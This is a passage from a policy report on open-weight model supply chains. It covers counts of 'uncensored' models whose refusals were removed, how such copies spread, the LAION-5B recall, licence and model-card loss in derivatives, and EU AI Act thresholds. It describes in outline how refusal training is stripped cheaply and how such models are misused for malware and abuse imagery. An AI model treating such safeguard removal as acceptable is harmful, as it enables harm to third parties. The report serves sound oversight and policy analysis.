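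One of the three largest copying accounts disappeared from Hugging Face, along with its 936 copies, after 10a Labs had finished collecting data. 10a Labs says these models persist as copies elsewhere. This is likely, because the account had only repackaged other people's models, and its removal would not have affected the original pages. But 10a Labs did not count how many of the 936 were still available in another form.

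10a Labs calls the copying accounts the narrowest point in the supply, since so few of them make so many of the copies. Removing all three would still leave the originals and about 3,960 copies, or 1.1 per original. Others could soon replace the lost copies, because conversion is largely automatic and Hugging Face offers a service for it. Ordinary users would also lose the harmless models that these accounts convert.

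Removal can still make a model harder to find, which matters because developers tend to use whatever is easiest to install. The study also searched GitHub, a site for sharing code, for applications that use uncensored models. Of these applications, 30% used the same family of models, mainly because a popular catalogue of models for home computers includes it by default. Removing one model from such a catalogue could affect more users than deleting hundreds of obscure model pages.

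### How reliable the counts are

A keyword search finds models whose publishers advertise them as uncensored. It misses uncensored models whose publishers don't mention it, and it can include models that still refuse requests despite their publishers' claims. Lin and colleagues tested two methods on 2,436 models whose status they had already determined from the models' descriptions. Keywords alone classified 74% correctly, and a Llama model that read the descriptions classified 85%. GPT-5 is probably better at this, but 10a Labs did not check GPT-5's labels by hand or measure how many models the search missed.

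Lin and colleagues also used keywords to collect models, but then trained a program to follow the links between models and their training data. A model fine-tuned on a dataset with all refusals deleted, for example, is probably uncensored even if its page doesn't say so. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, relied on keywords but tested some of the models.

| Study | Repositories | Latest data | How models were identified | Test of behaviour |
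|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10a Labs | 12,360, including 178 datasets | March 2026 | Keywords, then GPT-5 | None |
| Lin and colleagues | 11,598 | July 2025 | Mainly keywords, then links between models and data | 84 uncensored models answered 69.3% of harmful requests; 22 others answered 23.1% |
| Sokhansanj | 8,608 | September 2025 | Keywords | 20 modified models complied with 80.0% of unsafe requests; unmodified ones with 19.2% |

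The two sets of tests suggest that the labels usually indicate weaker refusals, although many "uncensored" models still refuse some requests. The totals cannot be read as a trend because each study counted different things. For instance, Sokhansanj's keywords included "roleplay", which also describes models that refuse harmful requests normally.

All three studies counted repositories, not distinct sets of weights. The same modified model in three formats can appear as three repositories, and one repository can hold several versions. The figure of 2.4 copies per original is therefore a ratio of repositories, and the number of different uncensored models is unknown.

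The 8,608 repositories that Sokhansanj counted were less than half a percent of the more than two million models on Hugging Face. Together they had 43.1 million recorded downloads, not much more than the 38.4 million for a single ordinary Qwen model. Download counts measure file transfers rather than people, since someone who sets up a new rented machine every day may download the same model each time.

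The figures for applications need the most caution. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub and classified 411 of them (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning their makers designed them for purposes such as hacking, fraud or writing malware. It called the rest ambiguous and had no category for harmless ones, though 16% of the applications process documents. Some only recommend an uncensored model. The applications had about 11,600 stars (GitHub's equivalent of a like) in total, or around seven each, so most probably have few users.

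Lin and colleagues found a much lower share. Two people read the GitHub projects that mentioned known uncensored models and identified 229 that used one. They judged 14 (6%) malicious, all for role-play or storytelling, and most of the rest benign. 10a Labs also searched for types of application, which may have turned up more hacking tools. Its 25% figure covers only the projects its search found, and most use of uncensored models happens on private machines.

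As a security firm, 10a Labs benefits commercially when a threat looks serious. It was open about the weaknesses of its method, but in places it assumes bad intentions, describing fine-tuning that removes refusals as malicious whatever the person wanted the model for. Its basic counts are more useful than these judgements of purpose.

### Community-built models in the counts

Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Mistral's models account for 84% of the Western entries whose source 10a Labs could identify, and Alibaba's Qwen for 80% of the Chinese ones. By these shares, the four corporate families account for roughly 78% of everything the study found. The study's text does not mention OLMo, Apertus or Pythia, but it gives separate figures for only the ten largest families. The remaining Western families together account for about 1,100 repositories. These may include some modified versions of community-built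 models, but there cannot be very many.

EleutherAI's models are prominent in the earlier study because Lin and colleagues counted any model without proper safeguards as uncensored. Four of the ten most downloaded models on their list are early EleutherAI models, GPT-J and three versions of GPT-Neo, which together had about 30 million downloads, a sixth of the total for all 11,598 models. These were base models that had never learned to refuse requests, so there were no refusals for anyone to remove. Sellers on underground forums have advertised malicious services that they say run on GPT-J. The study also includes a program that someone made by training a very small version of Pythia, another EleutherAI model, on Hitler's speeches and writings. The program answered nearly all of 192 hateful requests.

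OLMo and Apertus may be so hard to find in these counts because few people use them or because their refusals are harder to remove. The evidence favours low use. In Cao and colleagues' experiments, even harmless fine-tuning could greatly weaken OLMo 2's refusals, and the Apertus team routinely makes copies without refusals for its own tests. 10a Labs likewise thinks people modify Qwen mainly because it is so widely used.

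Microsoft's Phi family fell from 3.5% of uncensored repositories before March 2025 to 1.4% afterwards, although Microsoft kept releasing new versions. Sokhansanj suggests that Phi's safeguards are harder to remove, perhaps because of how Microsoft trains it for reasoning. But Phi's share could also have fallen because people lost interest in it or modified other families more.

Builders could separate the two explanations by comparing uncensored copies per million downloads in each family and measuring how much work it takes to remove each family's refusals. They would also have to account for people who use the published base model, which nobody has to label "uncensored". Until someone makes this comparison, a builder should assume that a community-built model as popular as Qwen would attract similar attention.

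### The case for uncensored models

People who make these models often say that users should decide what a program on their own computer will discuss. The developer of an automatic removal tool argued this in NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (May 2026). He compared AI to a search engine, which criminals can also use, and objected to a very small number of companies deciding which answers are acceptable. He also argued that if only powerful people have unrestricted models, this will "lock in power structures forever".

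The argument from user choice is strong when the user bears the consequences, as with dark fiction or frank health questions, but much weaker when the output harms someone else, such as the target of a scam, who has not agreed to anything. Lin and colleagues found that publishers most often described their models as generally uncensored, or as made for sexual or violent material. Only about 4% mentioned offensive hacking.

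The complaint about values is also partly justified. Many refusals reflect judgements that people reasonably dispute, and even the Apertus team's public charter reached the model largely through Alibaba's Qwen. However, the common removal methods are crude, so a person who suppresses refusals because they object to a model's political caution will also get a model that is more willing to write malware. People who dispute some refusals have a reason to change those particular ones, but not to remove all refusals.

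Over-refusal is a more practical complaint. Someone whose ordinary work questions sound alarming could reasonably want a less cautious version of a model such as Apertus 1.5. Fine-tuning the model on harmless requests paired with helpful answers might solve the problem more safely, but it requires suitable data and some skill. Removing every refusal now requires neither, which helps explain why people choose it.

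The head of an AI security company told NPR that modified models are useful for catching criminals and for cybersecurity research, and a counterterrorism researcher said that police may use them to simulate attacks. Safety teams need them to find out what a model knows. But most of these users could make a copy and keep it private. Publishing the copy saves others some work and makes experiments easier to repeat, but it also makes the copy available to people who want it for other purposes.

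The comparison with a search engine leaves out how a chatbot responds. The same counterterrorism researcher, Samuel Hunter, worries less about the information than about a cheerful assistant that praises a plan for violence, especially when the user has nobody else to talk to. NPR also reported that a person in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an uncensored model to research an attack. These accounts show that some people want to misuse these models, but they don't establish how much the models help them.

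Governments and large companies can already train their own models that don't refuse requests, so banning public copies would not take that ability away from them. This supports the developer's worry about unequal access, but it does not show that everyone needs help with every request. For the most dangerous subjects, spreading that ability more widely could leave the public worse off.

Many of the people who remove refusals from models are hobbyists who share their work for free, as the OpenAssistant volunteers did with the good answers they wrote. They use the same site and conversion services as the builders of safe models. Companies also take part. According to 10a Labs, one commissioned an uncensored model from a well-known hobbyist, and other accounts then published 73 compressed versions of it. Any rule aimed at "the community" would affect people with opposite intentions.

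### LAION-5B: an attempt to recall a dataset

The best-documented attempt by a community project to withdraw something it had released involved LAION-5B, an index of more than five billion links to pictures on the web, with captions. The index contains no pictures itself, but developers used it to download training data for image generators. In December 2023, researchers at Stanford University found more than 3,200 suspected images of child sexual abuse through the index (Fortune, 2023). They confirmed about a third of these as known or likely abuse material.

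LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December and asked everyone who had a copy to delete it or remove the suspect links. In its account of the repair, LAION (2024) complains that it learned of the findings from a journalist only a day before publication. An earlier private warning would have let it act sooner, but would not have affected the copies people already had.

LAION released a cleaned version on 30 August 2024. Child-protection organisations had given it lists of hashes, short codes calculated from a file or web address that identify it without showing its content. LAION had calculated the same kind of hashes for its images in early 2023 for a different purpose, so it could find matches without opening any suspect links. It removed the 2,236 links that matched.

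LAION calls this number an upper bound because many of the links probably no longer worked. But it is an upper bound only for material the organisations already knew about, since their lists could not identify abuse images that nobody had reported. LAION therefore also removed tens of millions of links that its automatic filters flagged as suspicious. Anyone with the old dataset can compare it with the new one and delete the removed links, but the extra deletions keep the comparison from revealing which few led to illegal images.

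This was a careful repair, and outsiders had been able to find the fault because the dataset was open. But people with old copies had to act themselves. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* had warned that it is hard to clean an open dataset, or stop its distribution, when no central body holds the data. LAION did not report how many people followed its advice.

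Models already trained on the data were a harder problem, because deleting links from an index does not change a model's weights. The best-known case is Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that Runway released in October 2022. In ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, David Thiel, who wrote the Stanford report, praised LAION's repair but said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models".

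Runway removed its copy of the model from Hugging Face in late August 2024, eight months after the finding, and described this as the planned retirement of old research models. That copy had been downloaded more than six million times in the month before, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024). The model and hundreds of versions derived from it were still available on another site. Later, someone on Hugging Face's user forum who could no longer open the original page was directed to another account with the same content.

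The abuse also continued after the withdrawal. In November 2024, *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials*, by the child-protection non-profit Thorn, reported that models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 were still the most popular means of generating child sexual abuse images in the offender communities it studied. Thorn blames both the illegal images in the training data and the combination of adult pornography with ordinary pictures of children. Removing only the known illegal links would not have stopped a model from combining the two.

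Some models have a documented link to a dataset containing abuse material but probably weren't trained on any of that material. *Mitigating Downstream Model Risks via Model Provenance* (2024) criticises the developers of PLIP, a model that does not generate images, for using 32,000 images from LAION-5B without checking them strictly enough for abuse material. Even if 3,200 of LAION-5B's 5.8 billion images were illegal, a random sample of 32,000 would have had less than a 2% chance of including one. Developers who keep records of their training data can check it for such images instead of guessing.

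A later case suggests that users can also work together to defeat a removal. 404 Media (2025) found in July that users had uploaded more than 5,000 image models of real people to a second large hub after the first banned such models. The second hub could delete them too, but the uploaders would still have copies to post elsewhere.

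## Licences, model cards and law: which obligations travel with a copy

Builders cannot recall a model that people have copied, but they can attach conditions to it through a licence or a policy that users accept before downloading. People who get the model from someone else learn of these conditions only if that person passes them on, and studies of Hugging Face suggest that this often doesn't happen. European law now also imposes duties on model builders, but it decides whether a modified model counts as new mainly by how much computing the modification used. Removing a model's refusals takes almost no computing.

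### Two kinds of licence

BigScience (2022) wrote a licence for BLOOM, one of a family called Responsible AI Licences (RAIL). Anyone may use, change and republish the model free of charge, except for 13 forbidden uses. These include exploiting minors, harassment, giving medical advice and predicting who will commit a crime. Anyone who republishes BLOOM or offers it as an online service must include the same restrictions as an enforceable term in their own agreement with users, and give recipients a copy of the licence. The duty also covers derivatives, including a new model trained to imitate BLOOM on text that BLOOM wrote.

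Under another clause, BigScience reserves the right to restrict misuse remotely and to update the model, and users must make reasonable efforts to run the latest version. The right to restrict misuse has little practical effect on copies that people run privately. The duty to update is more useful, but only if users hear that a new version exists.

BLOOM's licence expressly allows fine-tuning, and none of its 13 restrictions forbids making the model more willing to give harmful answers. Someone could train BLOOM to comply with every request and publish the result with the licence attached, and a breach would occur only if somebody used that version for a forbidden purpose.

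OLMo and Apertus are released under Apache 2.0, a common software licence that doesn't list forbidden uses. Anyone who passes the model on must include the licence text and keep the copyright and attribution notices. Ai2 had also written the ImpACT licences, which restrict use. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses* (2024) lists them alongside BigScience's among seven of this kind.

### The gate on Apertus 1.5

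The Apertus team added a separate acceptable-use policy. Anyone downloading version 1.5 from its official Hugging Face page must give contact details and accept the policy, and the site records this. Xu and colleagues say the gate also lets the team reach deployers with updates. The checkpoints from each stage of post-training have the same gate, so nobody can avoid it by choosing an earlier checkpoint on the official pages. The team does not claim that these arrangements are legally sufficient.

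| | BLOOM | OLMo | Apertus 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | RAIL | Apache 2.0 | Apache 2.0 |
| Forbidden uses | 13, in the licence | None in the licence | None in the licence; a separate policy at download |
| What a republisher must pass on | Use restrictions, licence and notices | Licence and notices | Licence and notices |
| How users learn of a new version | They must make reasonable efforts to use it | No duty in the licence | The team can contact people who registered |

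Someone who downloads a compressed copy from another account never sees the form, because Apache 2.0 lets that account republish the model without asking anyone to accept the policy. Even if the policy required republishers to pass it on, only the republisher would have agreed to that requirement. The new user has not agreed to the policy and will not receive the team's updates. Asking the model is not a reliable way to find out where it came from, because Apertus 1.5 sometimes names another company as its maker, particularly in languages with little training text.

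The gate is therefore more useful for contacting users than for preventing misuse. A hospital that downloads the official version would probably act on a warning about a fault, but a person planning fraud can give a false name or find a copy elsewhere.

### Whom the terms bind

BLOOM's licence is meant to bind later users through a chain of agreements. If someone passes on the weights without the restrictions, whether those restrictions still apply to the recipient depends on copyright. If BigScience owns a copyright in the weights, the recipient still needs permission to copy them, and the licence grants that permission only with the restrictions attached. If nobody owns a copyright, the restrictions are at most a contract, which normally binds only the people who agreed to it.

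Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, think American copyright law probably doesn't protect model weights, because weights may count as purely functional. They also doubt that contract law can make a licence's restrictions enforceable instead, because some American courts refuse to enforce contracts that forbid copying material copyright doesn't protect. No court had settled the matter when they wrote, so a builder can't safely assume that the restrictions are enforceable or that they aren't.

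By 2024, model makers had suspended some accounts, but none had sought money or a court order to enforce its terms, even though Henderson and Lemley saw perfect test cases. Stable Diffusion's terms, for instance, ban uses that would include fake intimate pictures of real people, but many users made them anyway. The San Francisco City Attorney sued the operators of websites that misused open models, but under a state law on business practices, so the case did not depend on anyone's licence.

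Hugging Face removed models related to the Chinese leader Xi Jinping in 2022 and 2023, and its staff publicly cited the licence of the underlying project, according to *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023). A host can act on a licence clause without waiting for a court to decide who owns the weights. It can also use a broad clause to remove political material, which is a reason to keep licence clauses narrow.

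Under California's AI Transparency Act, certain providers must require licensees to keep the function that marks content as AI-made, and must revoke the licence within 96 hours of learning that a licensee has removed it. A provider can revoke only the licences of people it knows about. In 2026 GitHub and other companies opposed updates to the act, saying that the revocation rule conflicts with open-source principles. Kühn (2026) calls that claim mistaken in *GitHub & other LLM-gen-AI Companies Urge You to Misdirect California Legislature*.

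### The case against use restrictions

Many advocates of open source reject all use restrictions. *Codes Bound by Ethics* (Singhal, 2024), written for the Free Software Foundation Europe, lists four freedoms, the first of which is to run a program for any purpose. The definition of open source AI on the page of the Open Source Initiative's *We Must Open the Frontier* (2026) also requires the freedom to use, study, modify and share a system. BLOOM is not open source by these standards, although BigScience published its weights and code.

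In April 2026 the Free Software Foundation called RAIL licences nonfree and unethical. Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses* quotes its reasons. The foundation objects that the licences limit what users may do but do not require the publisher to release source code or training data, so a publisher can look responsible while keeping power over its users. It also argues that the restrictions can prevent people from using a program for the common good. The foundation prefers strong copyleft licences, which require derivatives to keep the same freedoms, and public support for free software.

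The worry that licences can block good uses applies to BigScience, though the complaint about missing code hardly does. BLOOM's licence forbids providing medical advice. EPFL's researchers built medical models on Apertus, and depending on what those models do, the same work on BLOOM could have broken the licence. Someone using a model for fraud is already breaking the law and has little reason to fear a licence that nobody enforces.

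Supporters also see these licences as a way to set norms. A defence published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute argues that a licence tells people how its author wants them to behave. This may well influence universities and careful companies. But a model card or a separate policy can state the same norms without putting a useful medical project in breach of a licence. In *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary*, the lawyer Mitchell (2023) wondered how far BigScience's later, more general licence was meant to express concern and how far to pursue abusers. The lack of lawsuits supports his doubt. For a community-built model, a permissive licence with a separate policy seems better, unless the builder has the money and the will to go to court.

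### What happens to licences on Hugging Face

Use restrictions spread quickly after BLOOM. According to *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (2025), the share of models with them grew from almost none to over 20% in the 18 months from mid-2022. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) finds that licences with acceptable-use policies have been replacing unrestricted ones, as measured by downloads. When derivatives change licence, however, they tend to move towards unrestricted ones.

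Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected data on 1.86 million models and built family trees from the tags in which publishers name the model they started with. In about 48,000 of 320,065 inheritances (14.98%), the derivative had a different licence from its parent. Most changes were from restrictive licences to permissive or copyleft ones. Models under Google's Gemma licence most often changed to Apache 2.0 or MIT, although that licence requires republishers to pass on its terms. The trend is less clear for BLOOM. When licences are ordered so that as many changes as possible run from earlier to later, BLOOM's licence comes before Apache 2.0 but after the equally permissive MIT licence.

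The 14.98% is not a rate of violations, because developers can often lawfully release a derivative under a different licence, for example when the parent model uses Apache 2.0. The family trees also omit derivatives whose developers did not tag the parent model, and people who ignore a licence may be especially likely to leave that tag empty.

*From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) traced models into the software that uses them. The researchers chose 9,112 models with more than 20 likes from a pool of 1.6 million, searched GitHub for Python files that named them, and analysed the code to confirm that it loaded the model. This linked 6,999 models to 136,375 repositories. The researchers classed 35.5% of the links as violations of the model's licence. When a model had a licence written for machine learning, which usually includes use restrictions, the application's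 repository kept a licence of that kind only 0.4% of the time.

These figures probably overstate how often developers break a licence. About 85% of the violations were applications with a permissive licence that used a model with a machine-learning licence, and violations of other kinds of licence made up only about 5% of all links. Under two older sets of compatibility rules, made for ordinary software, 1.1% and 3.2% of links counted as violations. Many of the applications may also contain only a line of code that fetches the model from its official page, not the model itself. BLOOM's licence requires people who distribute or host the model to pass on its restrictions, and a developer who publishes that line of code may be doing neither. It is safer to conclude that someone who looks only at an application's licence will rarely learn that its model has restrictions.

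Developers often neglect the lighter duties of permissive licences too, which matters more for OLMo and Apertus. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) found that 95.8% of 4,077 models labelled with a permissive licence lacked the full licence text. Even when a model's page had the text and a copyright notice, only 5.75% of applications kept the notice. Developers evidently know how to do this, because 74.2% of the applications had complete licensing documents for their own code.

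A builder who chose the Apache label is unlikely to sue over a missing file. But the omission still weakens safety, because someone who doesn't know that a product runs on Apertus can't look up the model's test results or find out that it handles health questions worse in Serbian.

Model cards, which describe a model's purpose and limits, also get shorter from parent to derivative. Laufer and colleagues found that a parent's card is about twice as long as its derivative's, a difference of roughly 5,000 characters. About 30% of derivatives have cards with wording that marks them as automatically generated. Length is a rough measure, since a short card can link to a thorough one. The study also did not check whether safety information was lost. But a generated card can't include results from a safety test that the developer never ran, and fine-tuning can change what a model refuses enough to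 make the parent's results out of date.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act places duties on whoever puts a general-purpose AI model on the European market. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain which models and builders these duties cover. A model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or can generate images or video from text. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025) points out.

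A provider must keep technical documentation for the authorities, inform developers who build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. A provider outside the EU, such as the Apertus team in Switzerland, also needs an authorised representative in the EU. The open-source exemptions, which Open Future locates in Articles 53(2) and 54(6), remove the duties to keep documentation and inform developers, as well as the need for a representative, but the provider must still adopt a copyright policy and publish the training summary.

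To qualify for the EU's open-source exemption, a provider must use a free and open-source licence, earn no money from the model, and publish its parameters, architecture and usage information, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*. OLMo's Apache licence easily meets the licensing condition. Apertus has the same licence, but users must fill in a form to get its weights, so they may not count as fully public. BLOOM probably has a weaker case because its licence restricts use.

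The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, which the law presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Only providers of these models must test for dangerous behaviour and reduce the risks they find. For a smaller open model, the two remaining duties mainly protect authors and others with an interest in the training data. European law therefore did not require the Apertus team to do its hand tests before release, and a community project below the threshold could publish a model without refusal training and still meet its duties.

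The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate a model, order changes and have a model withdrawn, though a withdrawal order would not reach the copies of an open model. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) puts the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The office sent its first requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported in November that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

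### What a training summary can prove

The training summary is one of the few documents that outsiders have graded. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin scores how clear, complete and understandable each part of a summary is. It gave the Apertus 1.0 summary 92.9% for transparency (A) and 97.1% for usefulness (A+), the highest marks among the summaries in its initial research.

Version 1.5 scored 54.2% and 61.0% (C and C+) in AIAL's *Apertus v1.5* (2026). Nearly all of the drop came from one section, which scored 2.4% for transparency and zero for usefulness. In that section, the summary states that the team used crawlers, programs that collect material from websites, but gives no details. Most other sections kept their marks.

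Some of the missing information is probably in the technical report, where Xu and colleagues describe how they downloaded images from a very broad range of websites, in a way that resembled large-scale crawling, and checked each address against security blacklists. But the low grade is fair, because website owners should not have to search a long technical report to find out whether the team visited their site.

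A grade measures how well a provider filled in the form. Because the Apertus datasets are public, outsiders can also check the summary's answers against the data. Neither the grade nor that check measures how the model responds to a dangerous request.

AIAL also found the summary behind the gate on Hugging Face, which requires readers to give contact details, though the team had also posted an ungated copy on GitHub. A builder who restricts access to the weights should leave the safety documents open so that people who use unofficial copies can read them too.

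### When a modifier becomes a provider

Someone who changes a general-purpose model can become a provider with duties of their own. The guidelines suggest a threshold of one third of the computing used to train the original. Apertus shows how high this is. A common estimate for the operations needed to train a model is

C ≈ 6 · N · D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The factor of 6 stands for about two operations per parameter to make each prediction and four to work out how to adjust the weights.

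The Apertus team estimates that training its first 70-billion-parameter model took 6.74 × 10²⁴ operations. A modifier would reach the threshold at one third of this, about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations. At 6 operations per parameter per token, that is about 5.3 trillion tokens of further training.

| Training | Operations | Share of the original training |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on 1 billion tokens | 4.2 × 10²⁰ | 0.006% |
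| The 2 trillion tokens added for version 1.5 | 8.4 × 10²³ | 12% |
| Threshold for a modifier | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | 33% |
| Original 70-billion-parameter Apertus | 6.74 × 10²⁴ | 100% |
| Presumption of systemic risk | 10²⁵ | 148% |

The Apertus team added a large amount of training for version 1.5, but an outsider who did the same would have stayed well below the threshold. The added training brings the model's total to about 7.6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is still below the level at which systemic risk is presumed. Larger community-built models could exceed that level. A model with 375 billion parameters, the size of the largest K2 Horizon, would reach it after training on about 4.4 trillion tokens if it used every parameter for every token.

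The threshold makes sense for documentation. A laboratory that adds trillions of tokens has new training data to describe, while a school that fine-tunes a tutor on a few thousand examples does not need a model builder's paperwork. But the threshold is a poor measure of changes in safety. Removing refusals takes so little computing that someone who publishes an uncensored Apertus would almost certainly not become a provider under this rule.

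Other parts of the act apply to what people do with a model, whichever copy they have. Gao (2026) lists several in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business news service Yicai. Since August 2026, chatbots offered in Europe have had to tell users that they are dealing with AI. From 2 December 2026, the act also bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit content of people without their consent. The ban applies to a company that builds such a system from an unlabelled copy, even if the company never saw the original licence. The authorities still have to find the company, though, and they are much less likely to find a person who runs the same copy at home.
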